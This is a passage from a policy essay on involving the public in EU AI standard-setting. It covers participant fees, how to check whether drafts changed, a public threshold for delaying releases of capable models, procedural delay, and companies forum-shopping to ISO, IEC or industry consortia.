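The example uses NICE's rate of £300 for a full-day meeting, but also applies it to each day of reading because drafts of standards are long. Each of the six working group members has 20 days of meetings, 20 days of reading and two days of training. The Delphi takes half a day in total, paid at NICE's half-day rate of £150.

| Participants | Number | Paid days each | Fees |
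|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the working group | 6 | 42 | £75,600 |
| Panel, including the three who also join the group | 15 | 4 | £18,000 |
| Delphi participants | 100 | 0.5 | £15,000 |
| **Total** | | | **£108,600** |

Fees are only part of the cost. In the Quebec trial, compensating patients accounted for about a third of the extra cost. If the proportion were similar here, the total would be at least £326,000, and interpreters for three languages could raise it further.

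This is a substantial sum for one standard. If the other 24 members each spend 40 days on the work, at £600 a day (NICE's rate for a self-employed GP), their time costs £576,000. Participation would cost more than half as much as the experts' time.

The cost is much smaller relative to the EU grants to the Annex III organisations. At an assumed €1.15 to the pound, the example would cost about €190,000 a year, or under 5% of the grants. Six standards at once would take more than a quarter of them, which is too much to absorb without new money. The full procedure should be reserved for standards that determine how much harm is acceptable and who bears it. Published replies could be enough for a standard on log files.

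### Testing whether the text changed

The outside assessor checks whether each of ten invented hiring systems would pass under the technical members' outline from month 2 and under the final text. For example, a system with a low average error rate might pass under the outline but fail under a final text that limits the error rate for every group. This change affects what companies can sell, whereas a new paragraph on the importance of fairness might not change any of the ten results.

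The assessor also has to find out where a change came from, because many people influence a draft over two years, including Commission officials and the national bodies that comment on it. The group should therefore keep a dated list of proposals from the panel and the six members, recording what happened to each one and why. Comparing the drafts from just before and just after each panel meeting would also help identify the source of a change. Even so, the engineers might have thought of the same limit later on their own, and evidence from one working group cannot rule that out.

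Participation has not necessarily failed if all ten results stay the same, because the outline may already have been good or the group may have had sound reasons for rejecting the panel's proposals. The published replies would help readers judge whether it did.

### What differs for the most capable models

A standard on testing the most capable models would need different participants and more secrecy. Organisers should put the question of how much catastrophic risk to accept to randomly chosen members of the public and to people who would have to deal with an attack, such as hospital managers.

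The test tasks can stay confidential while the public debates the threshold for delaying a release. Suppose officials may delay a model's release until its developer has improved the safeguards. The public panel decides how many needless delays to safe models, *r*, would be as bad as one release of a dangerous model. If specialists estimate that the probability of a model being dangerous is *p*, releasing it has an expected harm of *p* × *r*, and delaying it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Officials should therefore delay the model when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*).

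If the panel sets *r* at 19, officials delay any model with more than a 5% probability of being dangerous. If it chooses 99, the threshold falls to 1%. The panel can choose *r* in public without seeing any tasks. A company that knows the threshold still doesn't know which test results would put its model above it.

This separation depends on honest estimates of *p*, which are very uncertain for a new kind of model. Specialists who think the public is too cautious could cancel out its choice by making their estimates slightly lower. At least two people from outside the testing body and the AI companies should see the closed results, under a confidentiality agreement, and report publicly on whether the estimates seem reasonable. The threshold should also be reviewed at least once a year, because several generations of models would be released during a 24-month procedure.

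### Would participation cause delay?

Standards already take a long time to write. The European Commission counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the EU's single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards. Delay can hurt the people a standard is meant to protect, since employers may go on using badly tested software while the group deliberates.

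The Quebec groups took 10% longer when they included patients. The same increase would add about ten weeks to the whole hiring project. Organisers can avoid some of this delay by recruiting the panel while the Commission is still drafting its request, and by running the Delphi while engineers work on other clauses. Agreeing on the harms early might even save time by preventing a dispute at the public enquiry, but nobody has tested this.

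The Commission seems to think speed and participation are compatible, because it promises both in its October proposal. It expects firmer deadlines and other changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, and it would strengthen the duty to include civil society. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that groups could use interim documents to show conformity before the full standard is ready. The panel should review these documents too, because otherwise the most important choices may be made before it meets.

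Deadlines can also exclude the people with the least time. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), JTC 21 now strictly limits the time for each phase of handling comments. ANEC supports timely standards but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. Publishing meeting dates months ahead and paying for a second expert would help small organisations keep up without slowing anyone else down.

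### Forum-shopping

If CEN and CENELEC demand more participation, companies may forum-shop, taking their work to a body whose rules suit them better. A German medical society that doesn't want patients on its panel could similarly aim for a lower class in the register. Companies working on AI standards have more bodies to choose from and more money at stake than medical societies do.

Drafting can most easily move to ISO or IEC, where consumer groups and unions have weaker rights. In June 2023, 34% of CEN's standards came from ISO and 74% of CENELEC's from IEC. ECOS notes that the agreements for these transfers are private, so the EU's rules on inclusion don't apply to them. The rules apply to any standard the Commission requests, but they are hard to enforce once drafting has moved to ISO or IEC. Neither EU law nor the Commission's guidance sets conditions for moving a requested standard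 to the international level.

The October proposal could open another route. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would allow greater use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under "defined conditions and safeguards". It would also let other organisations contribute to technical work that is urgent or highly specialised. AI safety is likely to qualify as both, so a company might prefer to write its specification in an industry consortium and then offer it to the Commission.

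The best approach is to attach the participation requirement to the presumption of conformity. The Commission would cite a standard, whoever wrote it, only if affected people had helped decide which harms it covers and what limits it sets. A company could still draft a standard at ISO or in a consortium, but it would gain little by avoiding the panel. The same condition should apply to the Commission's own common specifications.

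Other countries might object under world trade rules if the EU rejected an ISO standard only because of who wrote it. Members of the World Trade Organization must use international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, and the organization's principle of openness does not require balanced representation of consumers or workers. The agreements with ISO and IEC do allow Europe to depart from an international text that does not fit EU law. The Commission could send the text to a European panel, add limits where the law requires them, and cite the amended version.

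ECOS also suggests smaller steps. The Commission would issue guidance on when standards bodies may transfer requested work, and CEN and CENELEC would tell the Annex III organisations early where the drafting will take place. National bodies would vote for these organisations' liaison requests instead of abstaining. These steps need no new law and would help even if the October proposal stalls.

These measures have little effect on rules that don't depend on European legal status. An American company can follow the Frontier Model Forum's reports or a private agreement with its own government without seeking a presumption of conformity, though it has good reason to want one if it sells hiring software in Europe.
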